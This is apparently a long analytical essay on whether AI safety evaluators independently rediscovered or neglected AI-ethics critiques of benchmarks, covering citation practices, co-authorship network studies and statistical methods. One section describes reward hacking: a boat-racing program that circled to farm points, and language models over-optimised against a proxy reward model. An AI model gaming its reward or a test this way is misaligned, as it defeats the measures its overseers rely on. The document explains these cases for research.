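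However, Burden wrote in 2024 and cites Raji and colleagues, so he did not reach these points independently. They stressed that no dataset can contain everything, but he thinks a dataset does not need to, as long as evaluators can work out which features of a task make a system fail. He thinks leaderboards do more harm, because they reward researchers for raising a single number.

METR's team did know of the older tradition. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and two others that applied item response theory to AI systems. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo contribute to the newsletter that published the criticism of Apollo, and the citation gives them the kind of credit requested there.

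### Small samples and ambiguous answers

Researchers in machine learning and language technology had their own complaints about tests. In the 2020 paper *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Dallas Card and colleagues found that many experiments on language technology had too little statistical power, meaning they were too small to reliably detect the improvements that researchers typically reported. Apollo Research included this paper in its list of work that pointed towards a science of evals.

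Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, used Card's work to set one of four standards for a good benchmark. A few thousand test items are usually enough to distinguish a system with 80% accuracy from one with 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% also removes one in twenty of the remaining errors, but they estimate that detecting it takes about a hundred times as much data. A benchmark of fixed size therefore gets worse at comparing models as they improve.

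They also require answers to be correct and unambiguous. They ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some pedants and regulators have said yes. A model can learn from thousands of such items which answer most people give, and then score higher than any one person, who can only report her own opinion. Researchers may then claim superhuman understanding when the model has only learned to guess the majority view.

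Bowman and Dahl put validity first on their list. They write that if one system clearly beats another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. They admit there is no general way to prove that a particular benchmark measures an abstract task. They reached this problem, known as construct validity, largely through difficulties in their own field.

Samuel Bowman knew those troubles well from helping to create GLUE, SuperGLUE and CrowS-Pairs, three of the benchmarks that the ethics-side critics discussed. When his team asked other researchers to submit tasks for SuperGLUE in 2019, it left out most of them because BERT already matched human performance on them. By 2021 models had largely mastered the rest too. He later worked on AI safety at the AI company Anthropic, so criticism of benchmarks could have reached safety evaluators through him as well as through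 Raji or Wallach.

But Bowman and Dahl's paper has ties to AI ethics. They thank Emily Bender and cite work by her and by Blodgett, and their fourth standard is that a benchmark should discourage socially harmful biases. A safety evaluator who learned about benchmarks from Bowman could have picked up some of Bender's ideas without seeing her name.

### The boat that never finished the race

Alignment researchers came to distrust scores because they had watched programs exploit them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described "reward hacking" in 2016, and OpenAI published an example that year. Its researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program circled a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. Its boat crashed and caught fire, but it scored about 20% higher than human players. In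 2018 Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind began publishing a list of such cases.

Safety evaluators often invoke Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of it by training language models to get high scores from an automatic scoring model that stood in for a more trusted one. Both scores rose at first, but after a certain point the trusted model's score fell while the other kept rising.

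Anyone who knows these cases will doubt a benchmark that companies compete on. But Goodhart's law describes what happens when people target a measure, and a test can be invalid before anyone tries to beat it. Arrest records, for example, were a poor measure of crime before any company trained a program on them. Alignment research therefore leads more directly to the critics' warning about leaderboards than to their demand that researchers first define the construct they want to measure.

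Safety evaluators could have reached most of the critics' technical claims through these four routes. Psychologists and researchers who study AI evaluation insist on defining what a test measures and are wary of claims about general ability. Language researchers look for flawed test items, and alignment researchers expect people and programs to game a score. Only the third route, language research, comes close to the claim that benchmarks embed choices about whose interests count, and it does so in the work of Bowman and Dahl, who were already in touch with the ethics side.

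This could explain why safety evaluators often discuss validity but seldom discuss interests. But selective reading would produce the same pattern. An evaluator who read all six critiques and used only what helped her build a better test would also leave out the politics.

### What would count as evidence of independence

Safety evaluators could plausibly have reached the same points independently, but that does not prove they did. Drafts, notes or emails could show whether they did, but outsiders rarely see them. Five other kinds of evidence are easier to find.

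A paper that predates the ethics critiques cannot have borrowed from them, so an earlier date is the strongest evidence of independence. This applies to Hernández-Orallo's 2017 work, but not to anything safety evaluators wrote in 2024 or later, unless they had already made the point elsewhere. Different sources are also good evidence when an author cites them in detail and visibly uses them. Different vocabulary is weaker evidence, because people put borrowed ideas into their own words, often without meaning to hide anything. Having no people in common would also suggest that the two groups worked independently, but this is hard to establish in a field where researchers attend the same few conferences.

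Scholars of medieval manuscripts work out which scribe copied from which by looking for shared mistakes, because two scribes can both write the correct word without copying but will seldom make the same mistake. Apollo's reading list dates Card's 2020 paper to 2023 and misspells the researcher Melanie Sclar's name as "Scalar". If a later reading list contained both mistakes, its author almost certainly copied from Apollo. Two groups that make different mistakes probably worked separately.

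| Evidence | METR's time horizon | Apollo's "Are we measuring the right quantity?" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier date | Partly: exam theory is much older than the critiques, and forecasts using a similar idea date from 2020 | No: it came three years after *Measurement and Fairness* |
| Different sources | Yes: textbooks on exam theory and writing on AI forecasts | Partly: mainly technical papers, but also a 2020 paper by Raji and others |
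| Different vocabulary | Yes: "time horizon", "messiness" | Yes: "bad proxies", "overfit" |
| Different mistakes | Yes: it assumed that each doubling of task length adds equal difficulty | Too little detail to compare |
| No shared people | No critic among the authors or the people they thank | The post credits several of the critics for other work |

The case that METR reached its points independently is strong. Kwa and colleagues trace the idea of a time horizon to a 2023 forum post by the researcher Richard Ngo, who suggested describing an AI system by how long experts would take to match its work. They also mention similar ideas in 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra on how much computation advanced AI would need. They cite none of the six critiques. Nguyen and Fithian later found a mistake in the assumption about doublings, but Kwa and colleagues could not have copied it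 from Raji or Jacobs, who had proposed no such scale.

The objection to Merton's list also applies to METR's case. A time horizon measures AI systems, while the critiques are mostly about how such measurements go wrong. The two overlap where Kwa and colleagues complain that benchmarks consist of artificial tasks, and where they ask whether their own results hold for real work. They rated tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is a serious answer to a question like Raji's, which the team seems to have reached independently.

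The evidence on Apollo is mixed. Its wording is that of machine learning and alignment research. It asks how to avoid overfitting to "the wrong concepts", suggests attacking a definition the way testers attack a model, and proposes measuring how much computation it takes to bring out a behaviour. None of this sounds like Jacobs and Wallach. But its authors knew some of the critics' other work, and the question is too short to show where it came from. The question probably arose independently, mainly because it is so obvious. For the same reason, Apollo would deserve little credit for originality even if it had been first.

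### A common ancestor

Two papers can also make similar points because both draw on the same older work. Jacobs and Wallach took the concept of construct validity from the social sciences, and a safety evaluator could do the same without reading their paper. In that case neither paper has borrowed from the other, but both should credit the psychologists who developed the concept.

In the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) takes his definition of construct validity from Cronbach and Meehl. He cites Raji and colleagues among those who want benchmarks to meet such standards, and Jacobs and Wallach on why accurate measurement matters to fairness and governance. These citations take a few lines and let readers see who supplied the concept and who applied it to AI.

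Kearns's thesis also contains a good example of two groups making different mistakes. Social scientists and computer scientists had both tried to estimate the abilities behind language models' benchmark scores. The social scientists used methods designed for people, looking for a few hidden factors to explain why some test-takers do well on many tests. But larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so what looked like a general ability was often little more than the size of the model. The computer scientists understood the effect of size, but they ignored measurement error, and their estimates fitted the quirks of the particular benchmarks they had used. Kearns says the two groups approached the problem "from opposite ends". Each group overlooked what the other knew well, as one would expect if they had worked separately.

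One can distinguish direct borrowing from reliance on a common source by looking for something the critics added. An evaluator who checks convergent and discriminant validity could have learned to do so from any textbook. But one who goes through the same seven kinds of validity as Jacobs and Wallach, in the same order, has probably used their paper or one based on it. Repeating Raji's definition of a benchmark would be similar evidence of borrowing. Kwa and colleagues' paper and Apollo's post contain no such evidence.

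### Did the critics overlook older work themselves?

The ethics-side critics can also be accused of rediscovering earlier ideas, and Burden comes closest to doing so. He notes that Raji and colleagues argue that many benchmarks lack construct validity, then writes that this is "not a new observation". He cites a 2000 paper in which Alexander Meystel distinguished a machine's performance on a task from its intelligence. But in the same sentence, Burden grants that Raji and colleagues were the first to put the problem formally in terms of construct validity, and he does not accuse them of hiding or ignoring anything.

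Raji and colleagues quote older complaints about machine learning research and draw on a 1995 proposal to replace competitions between programs with controlled experiments, so they do not seem to have thought that criticism of benchmarks began with them. Jacobs and Wallach wrote mainly about systems that make decisions about people, so they had less reason to look for papers on machine intelligence.

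A stronger charge is that Raji and colleagues should have built on Hernández-Orallo's work in particular, which was recent, dealt with general ability, and offered an alternative to the benchmarks they criticised. Omitting a relevant theory weakens a paper only if the theory would have changed the argument. Most of their argument concerns how ImageNet and GLUE came about and what people claimed for them, which a theory of machine abilities would not have told them. But the theory might have changed their conclusion that no dataset can measure general ability, since Hernández-Orallo's school thinks that well-chosen test items can reveal abilities that go beyond the items.

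Merton used the term "adumbrationism" for the habit of finding faint hints of an idea in older work and declaring that the idea was never new. Somebody who claims that Meystel's distinction already contained everything in the museum paper is doing this, and so is somebody who traces every question that Apollo asked to *Measurement and Fairness*. Evaluators who use the critics' ideas, such as Raji's definition of a benchmark, should still cite them, even if the critics themselves overlooked earlier papers.

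### When the excuse runs out

An author who reaches a point independently can be excused for leaving out earlier work she did not know, but only until someone shows her that work. In June 1858 Charles Darwin, who had been working on natural selection for some twenty years, received a letter in which Alfred Russel Wallace set out much the same theory. Darwin had reached the theory on his own, but he did not ignore the letter, and within two weeks his friends had both men's papers read at the same meeting of the Linnean Society in London.

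Isaac Newton behaved worse in his long quarrel with Gottfried Leibniz over who discovered calculus first. The first edition of Newton's *Principia*, in 1687, contained a passage that seemed to accept that Leibniz had discovered it independently, but after the quarrel Newton left the passage out of the third edition. Historians now agree that both men discovered calculus independently, but this does not excuse Newton for removing the acknowledgement.

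No safety evaluator discussed here is known to have done this. The newsletter's published complaint about Apollo did not name the earlier work. A clearer hint came in July 2024, when Burden discussed both Apollo's call for a science of evals and Raji's critique in one paper. Apollo's staff may not have read it, and a mention in someone else's paper is a much less reliable way to inform them than an email giving the title of *Measurement and Fairness*.

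An author who receives such notice can hardly add a reference to a printed paper, so it is fair to look for one in her next paper on the subject. Apollo's post is a web page, so its authors can still add a reference there.

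## How separate are the two research communities?

The case for independent discovery is stronger if the two fields have little contact. Roytburg and Miller made the largest attempt to measure who works with whom, published as a preprint in December 2025 and as a conference paper in 2026. They found that researchers mostly co-author papers with others in their own field. The finding is probably right in direction, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, and none of it concerns citations.

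### From 102,329 papers to 6,442

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI or machine learning in general, five cover language technology, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or security. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, were not yet out.

Roytburg and Miller first kept any paper that matched at least one keyword on their safety or ethics lists. The safety list includes technical terms such as "reward hacking" but also everyday words such as "testing" and "validation", so many irrelevant papers passed. In a trial on 225 papers with known labels, this filter caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, with false positive rates of 41% and 56%. Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to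 check whether each of the 11,831 remaining papers was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics, which left 6,442.

Two annotators then checked 120 of the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111; one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. The preprint reports their agreement with each other as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that is the raw agreement rate (111/120). Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so the real kappa must be lower. The filter still seems to have worked well.

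Papers were classified by their keywords, not by the language model. Those with only safety keywords counted as safety (2,874), those with only ethics keywords as ethics (2,959), and the remaining 609 as mixed. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining to applicants why they were refused a loan could count as safety research. Neither list contains "benchmark" or "construct validity", so a critique of benchmarks would have entered the collection only if it contained another listed keyword.

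### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller drew two networks from these papers. The first links people who have written together, and includes only authors with at least two papers. The second links papers that share an author. Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1% among authors and 71.2% among papers. It would be about 50% if people chose their co-authors at random from two groups of similar size.

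The figure is lower for papers because someone who writes one paper with safety researchers and another with ethics researchers directly links the two papers, even if her two groups of co-authors never meet.

Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted lines to mixed authors, who make up 51% of the author network, but one can work backwards from their other figures. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' are with other ethics researchers. For every line between the two groups, there must then be about 2.77 lines within safety (0.735 ÷ 0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682 ÷ 0.318). Roughly 4.92 of every 5.92 lines are therefore within a group, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure. The same calculation gives 71.2% for papers.

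This arithmetic rules out a separate mixed group, so Roytburg and Miller seem either to have dropped the links to mixed authors or to have assigned each mixed author to one field. If they dropped the links, the 83.1% describes only the half of the authors whose papers never matched a keyword from the other field's list, and it leaves out the people most likely to carry an idea from one field to the other.

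The method also creates some of the homophily, because it labels authors using the same papers that connect them. If two students have written only two papers, both on fairness and both together, they have identical keywords and therefore identical labels, so the link between them always counts as homophily.

Roytburg and Miller tested whether chance could explain their result. They kept the network fixed, reassigned the labels at random 1,000 times, and found that homophily was almost never as high. In a second test, they kept each author's number of connections but rewired the connections at random, and got a similar result. Neither test addresses the problem of the two students, because shuffling breaks the link between a person's label and their papers. Some real separation probably remains, since fewer than a tenth of the papers use keywords from both lists, but these tests cannot show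 how much.

### A few people in the middle

According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The table behind this claim covers authors, not papers. It shows that the 5% of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

| Share of safety–ethics paths that run through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Lines reconnected |
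|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| The top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, the top 5% of researchers still lie on 86.4% of the paths between the two groups, so the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. A few people write many papers with many co-authors, and most paths between any two groups of researchers will run through them.

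Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile, and write that the loss after removing the top authors "far outpaces the decay in our null models" (the networks with shuffled labels or reconnected lines). But in their table, the loss is smaller in the real network than in either null model. Removing 200 authors lowers the top 5%'s share by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with reconnected lines.

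Their best evidence of a gap is the share of pairs that a chain of co-authors can connect within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of the pairs with one author from each side, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. The gap is real but modest. The table also shows that at five and seven steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Safety researchers form a fairly dense network, while ethics researchers are scattered.

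### The preprint and the published version

The published paper appeared in the proceedings of the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, an organisation that tries to bring the two fields together. Its results are the same as the preprint's. Roytburg and Miller shortened the abstract, cutting a sentence that said removing a few authors or papers dramatically increases segregation, but they kept a similar claim in the main text. The abstract still mistakenly refers to 5% of papers. Roytburg and Miller also added a link to their code and data, and a note that they had no outside funding.

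The published version omits the preprint's appendices, which contain the keyword lists, the checks on the filters and the table of steps. Its readers won't learn that "testing" counts as a safety keyword, or how loosely connected ethics researchers are to one another. The preprint is the better version for anyone who wants to judge the method.

### Why co-authorship cannot settle the question of credit

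Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because writing a paper together is a clear sign of engagement with someone's work. They acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the fields. People regularly cite authors they could never have worked with. For example, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues cite Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper, although no chain of co-authorship in recent conference papers connects them to either man.

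The collection also misses much of the work on safety evaluation. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they are not peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting a paper twice, and they did not collect blog posts. None of the six safety evaluation works discussed earlier could have been in their data, since Apollo's is a blog post and the other five date from 2026. The twelve conferences do include FAccT, where Jacobs and Wallach presented *Measurement and Fairness*. The study therefore covers the critics of benchmarks better than it covers the safety researchers who may have overlooked them.

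### Are the two fields starting to sound alike?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the two fields write about. The March 2026 version of their paper covers 3,550 papers up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers are everything published at two conferences, FAccT and AIES, since both began in 2018, except talk and workshop proposals. No peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with safety, so they took 383 of the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review of their own and 1,397 from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. The organisations include OpenAI, METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

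This collection includes preprints, so it probably represents safety evaluators better than Roytburg and Miller's does. But it leaves out blog posts, and Apollo Research is not among the organisations listed. The ethics half also has gaps, since only two of the six critiques, *Measurement and Fairness* and *Stochastic Parrots*, appeared at either conference.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the fields with a program that converts each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. By this measure, the two fields have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that AI writing tools may have contributed by making abstracts sound the same. Another possible reason is that researchers in both fields now spend much of their time studying the same chatbots.

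One of the two authors also read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories from a list of risks. No second reader checked the choices. Researchers in both fields were concerned about inflated benchmarks, leaked test questions and unsuitable metrics, though ethics researchers were more interested in fairness and safety researchers in misuse and loss of control. The list of risks itself includes unreliable benchmarks twice, as "unreliability of benchmarks" under misinformation in the ethics half and as "benchmark inflation" under system misspecification in the safety half.

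So the fields overlap on the subject of this dispute, and researchers in one can either borrow ideas from the other or rediscover them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh base their warning about rediscovery on their description of groups that share conferences but divide up the work, along the lines of "you handle fairness, we handle alignment". They give no example of a rediscovered idea, and they could not have found one in their data, because titles and abstracts don't show whom a paper cites.

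### Six schools of evaluation

Other divisions also matter besides the one between safety and ethics. Burden and colleagues described six traditions of AI evaluation that differ widely in size and aims.

| School | Papers | What its members typically do |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 | Compare systems by their average score on standard tasks |
| Exploratory | 18 | Test a hypothesis about how a system reasons, often with methods from psychology |
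| Construct-oriented | 15 | Estimate an underlying ability from a system's answers |
| Evals | 13 | Look for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | 10 | Seek guarantees that a system, such as a self-driving car, stays within safe limits |
| Real-world impact | 4 | Measure what happens when people use a system |

A few papers belong to two schools and count twice, and the sizes are only a rough guide because the team picked the papers.

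The schools draw on different disciplines. Most researchers who do construct-oriented work have a background in psychology or cognitive science, while Burden and colleagues associate evals with security and biology. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may work with biologists but with nobody who has validated a questionnaire. She could miss the literature on construct validity without having any opinion about AI ethics.

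Burden and colleagues did not count citations between the schools, so they did not measure how much the schools overlook each other. They also deliberately looked for papers that differed from one another, which is sensible when mapping a field but probably makes the schools look further apart than a random sample would. They found one common combination, the use of both benchmarks and evals by developers of the most advanced systems.

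The survey by Burden and colleagues has no obvious category for the ethics-side critiques. They set aside work on the validity of evaluations because it applies to every school. They cite Raji and colleagues' museum paper once, for the point that a benchmark result depends on the particular test items. A safety evaluator who used the survey to learn what she had missed would find that paper, but probably not the seven kinds of validity.

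### Forums, friends and the habit of not publishing

The way newcomers learn AI safety may also keep them from finding the critiques. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community sustains itself, examining its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close-knit networks with a shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone comes to think alike.

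Ahmed and her colleagues describe a typical career. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and takes a job at an AI company, where she follows safety research through the same forums. Such a person could design evaluations for years before anyone recommended *Measurement and Fairness* to her. The study covers only the safety community, so it is not evidence that this community is more closed than others. Doctoral students in AI ethics presumably also read what their supervisors and friends recommend.

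David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, describes in the forum post *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) how he urged several safety researchers outside universities to submit their work to machine learning conferences. They replied that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write conference papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Krueger added a more cynical explanation, that not publishing protects researchers from competitors with more skill or experience.

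Transformer, an online publication whose main funder also pays for much AI safety research, later presented these replies as the reasons that non-academic safety researchers tend to give. Krueger had claimed less, calling his post a "stylized recounting of a few conversations" and saying he did not mean safety researchers at universities or at the companies that build large models.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether publishing was worthwhile. One, who works on neuroscience and alignment, was confident that he had reached far more neuroscientists through informal channels than he would have through journals. Another warned that forum writers can easily believe they are making progress when reviewers would quickly reject the work as "duplicative of work you're unaware of". A later commenter said that safety researchers had moved significantly towards academic publishing over the previous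 two years.

Krueger's three replies are about writing papers, but publishing also affects what people read, even though anyone can read a FAccT paper without submitting one. Authors have to write a related work section, reviewers can point out missing references, and conferences introduce people to strangers. Reviewers don't reliably catch missing references, though. Transformer reports that overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly leave the job to ChatGPT, and even a conscientious machine learning expert may never have heard of Jacobs and Wallach.

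Publishing habits also do not fully explain why three of the six safety evaluation works cite none of the critiques. Only Apollo's post comes from the kind of organisation Krueger had in mind. The other two, by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues and by Nguyen and Fithian, come from universities.

Academics also contributed to the distance. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the paper on the two interpretability communities, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Both were talking about academics in general rather than AI ethics researchers. Still, a young safety researcher who expected that reception had little reason to seek out academic conferences.

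### Distance, ignorance and disdain

So a safety evaluator who leaves out the critiques has plausibly never heard of them. She probably has few co-authors in AI ethics and learned the field from people who also have few, and she may work in a school of evaluation with its own vocabulary. But this separation doesn't show that citations are missing. We can only find out how often safety papers cite the critiques by checking their reference lists. Three of the six safety evaluation works cite at least one, so some safety evaluators evidently know of them.

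The separation between the two fields also doesn't explain Apollo's omission well. Its researchers had already turned to AI ethics research and still missed the most relevant paper there, perhaps because they were looking for examples of evaluation rather than arguments about measurement.

It is even harder to infer contempt from the distance between the two communities. Roytburg and Miller suggest that two disagreements underlie the separation. Some people in AI ethics think that talk of distant catastrophes takes money and attention away from people AI already harms. Some engineers think that demands for justice are too vague to build into a system. Both complaints exist, but the network would look the same whether people avoided each other out of contempt, had different funders, or were busy with different problems.

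A comparison with two fields of AI that have no quarrel, such as computer vision and speech recognition, would help show whether the gap between safety and ethics is unusual. If researchers in those two fields co-author papers just as rarely, hostility is not needed to explain the gap. Roytburg and Miller compared their co-authorship network only with scrambled versions of itself, which shows that the gap is not due to chance but does not show whether other fields are as far apart.

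## How could anyone measure whether credit was given?

The obvious way to measure credit is to divide the number of papers that cite the critiques by the number that should have. Counting the papers that cite them only takes patience, but the second number is hard to determine because people disagree about which papers should have cited the critiques.

In *Forgotten Knowledge*, a study of NLP papers, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) define "citational amnesia" as the tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from the past. They measured the age of references instead of amnesia itself, which they say can't be measured directly because "enough", "relevance" and "good" all require expert judgement. But the age of a safety evaluation paper's references doesn't show whether it should have cited Jacobs and Wallach. A study of whether the critiques were credited therefore has to begin with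 a rule about which papers count as relevant critiques.

### Two rules for the bottom of the fraction

One way to choose papers for a study of credit is by source. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected most of their safety papers from labs, institutes and individual researchers, and the study could include every paper on such a list. This would protect the researchers from the charge of choosing papers to suit their conclusion. But most safety papers never discuss what a test measures and had no reason to cite the critiques, so the citation rate would be far too low. If the study also excluded blog posts, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did, it would miss Apollo's.

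The other rule selects papers by their wording, like the keyword lists in Roytburg and Miller's first filter. A researcher could take every safety paper that contains the term "construct validity". People who know the term have usually read about it and may have seen the critiques there, so this time the rate would be too high. The rule would again exclude Apollo's post, which never uses the term. A keyword rule is especially bad at finding rediscovery, since people who rediscover an idea often don't know its established name.

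The two rules can give very different citation rates. Suppose labs publish 200 safety papers, and 40 of them discuss whether a test measures what it should. Ten of those 40 use the term "construct validity". Eight of the 40 cite a critique, including six of the ten that use the term, and none of the other 160 papers cites one. The citation rate is 4% under the first rule (8 of 200) and 60% under the second (6 of 10). Reading all 200 papers and counting only the relevant 40 would give 20% (8 of 40).

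The closest thing to such a study concerns a different pair of fields. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and an evaluation metric scores answers to measure how good a model is, so the two do nearly the same job. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, took up to 300 papers a year from each field for 2021 to 2025 and looked up what they cited. He assigned the cited papers to fields by words in their titles and abstracts, such as "metric" for evaluation metrics and "reward" or "policy" for reward models. Fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to the other. He warns against relying on the exact figures, because they depend on the keywords. He included "policy" at the risk of counting too many papers, and left out "evaluation" because it would have matched any paper that discusses its own results.

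Gehrmann also tested whether the separation did any harm, which can't be learned from counting citations. Researchers who built a test for reward models had concluded that difficult translations require more sophisticated methods of judging. He ran a three-year-old translation metric on the same test. For translations from English into Chinese, it identified the better one 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the best large language model. For Chinese into English, it managed only 59%, compared with 77% for the model. The neglected work would have solved part of the problem. In the dispute over benchmarks, a similar test would be to remove the flawed items from StereoSet and see whether a safety paper that uses it would still reach the same conclusion.

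The best way to decide which papers are eligible is to read the candidates and keep those that make at least one of the critics' five claims. This is slow, and it gives only the share of papers that could have cited the critiques rather than the share that should have, because an author who reached a claim independently may not have owed the critics credit.

### Compared with whom?

Suppose a study finds that 30% of eligible safety papers cite a critique. Readers can't tell whether that is low without knowing how often other AI researchers cite one. Researchers who evaluate translation programs or medical chatbots may cite the critiques just as rarely when they make the same claims. If so, the omission is a habit of AI researchers in general, and it would be unfair to blame safety evaluators for it.

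Here is another invented example. A researcher finds 20 eligible safety papers, of which 6 cite a critique, and 20 eligible papers on other kinds of AI evaluation, of which 12 do. It is tempting to announce that safety researchers give half as much credit. But 20 is a small number, and the researcher should first calculate how far chance could have moved each rate. A common method is the Wilson interval:

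(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of papers, and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. The interval is about 15–52% for the safety papers and 39–78% for the others, so both groups might cite the critiques about 45% of the time. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the rates are equal, and a direct comparison is better. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time according to one standard test and 11% according to a more cautious one. This is a reason to collect more papers, but it isn't enough evidence to accuse anyone.

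The researcher should have worked out beforehand how many papers she needed. With 20 in each group, she had only about an even chance of detecting a real gap between 30% and 60%. For an 80% chance she needs about 42 in each group, from the formula

*n* = (1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *m* is their average. Smaller gaps require far more reading. To distinguish 40% from 50%, she would need about 390 papers in each group, and there may not be that many eligible safety papers in the world.

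The same arithmetic applies to the check of six safety evaluation works, three of which cite a critique. Even if those six had been a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of all such works that cite one would run from 19% to 81%.

### Do AI researchers forget everyone?

Safety evaluators might overlook papers from 2021 simply because people in AI prefer to cite new work. Singh and colleagues examined about 71,500 NLP papers and found that 62% of the works they cited were from the previous five years. Works at least ten years old fell from about 30% of references in 2014 to about 17.5% in 2021.

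Much of this change came from authors adding new references. Reference lists grew by about 42% over the same seven years, and a rough calculation from these figures suggests that the average paper cited only about a sixth fewer old works in 2021 than in 2014.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, objected that NLP is not unusual in the age of the works it cites. They calculated the average age of the works cited in about 300,000 preprints posted between 2013 and 2022 across 15 subject areas.

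| Subject area | Average age of references, 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (general) | 17.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Natural language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| High-energy physics | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| Differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

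All four AI fields cite newer work than they used to, while physicists and mathematicians cite older work. Nguyen and Eger write that the average age of work cited in AI roughly halved, from above 12 years to below 7. The size of that drop depends heavily on an odd 2013 figure for general AI, which fell to 12.2 years in 2014. The trend is still clear without it, since the average for the four fields falls by about a third from 2014 onward.

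Nguyen and Eger attribute this to growth in the field, not bias. Submissions to the main NLP conferences rose fivefold in those years, so there was far more recent work to cite. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Citation Amnesia*. They sampled papers from 20 fields published between 1980 and 2023 and found that many fields had begun to cite less old work. The average age of references had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning. To test the growth explanation, they divided each field's average by the logarithm of the number of papers it published that year. The NLP figure still fell by 10.4%.

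This adjustment doesn't answer the objection. When a field grows, the number Wahle and colleagues divide by also grows, so the adjusted age falls even if people go on citing works of the same age. Their correlations are a better argument. In computer science, the age of references rose along with the number of papers between 2000 and 2010, then fell as the number kept rising over the next decade, so growth alone can't explain both changes.

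It hardly matters for the critiques who is right. When Apollo published its post in January 2024, the critiques were three or four years old, about the median age of a reference in the AI papers of 2022. By 2026 they were somewhat older than the typical reference, so a preference for new work might explain a few omissions. It is unlikely to explain an omission in a paper that cites Cronbach and Meehl (1955).

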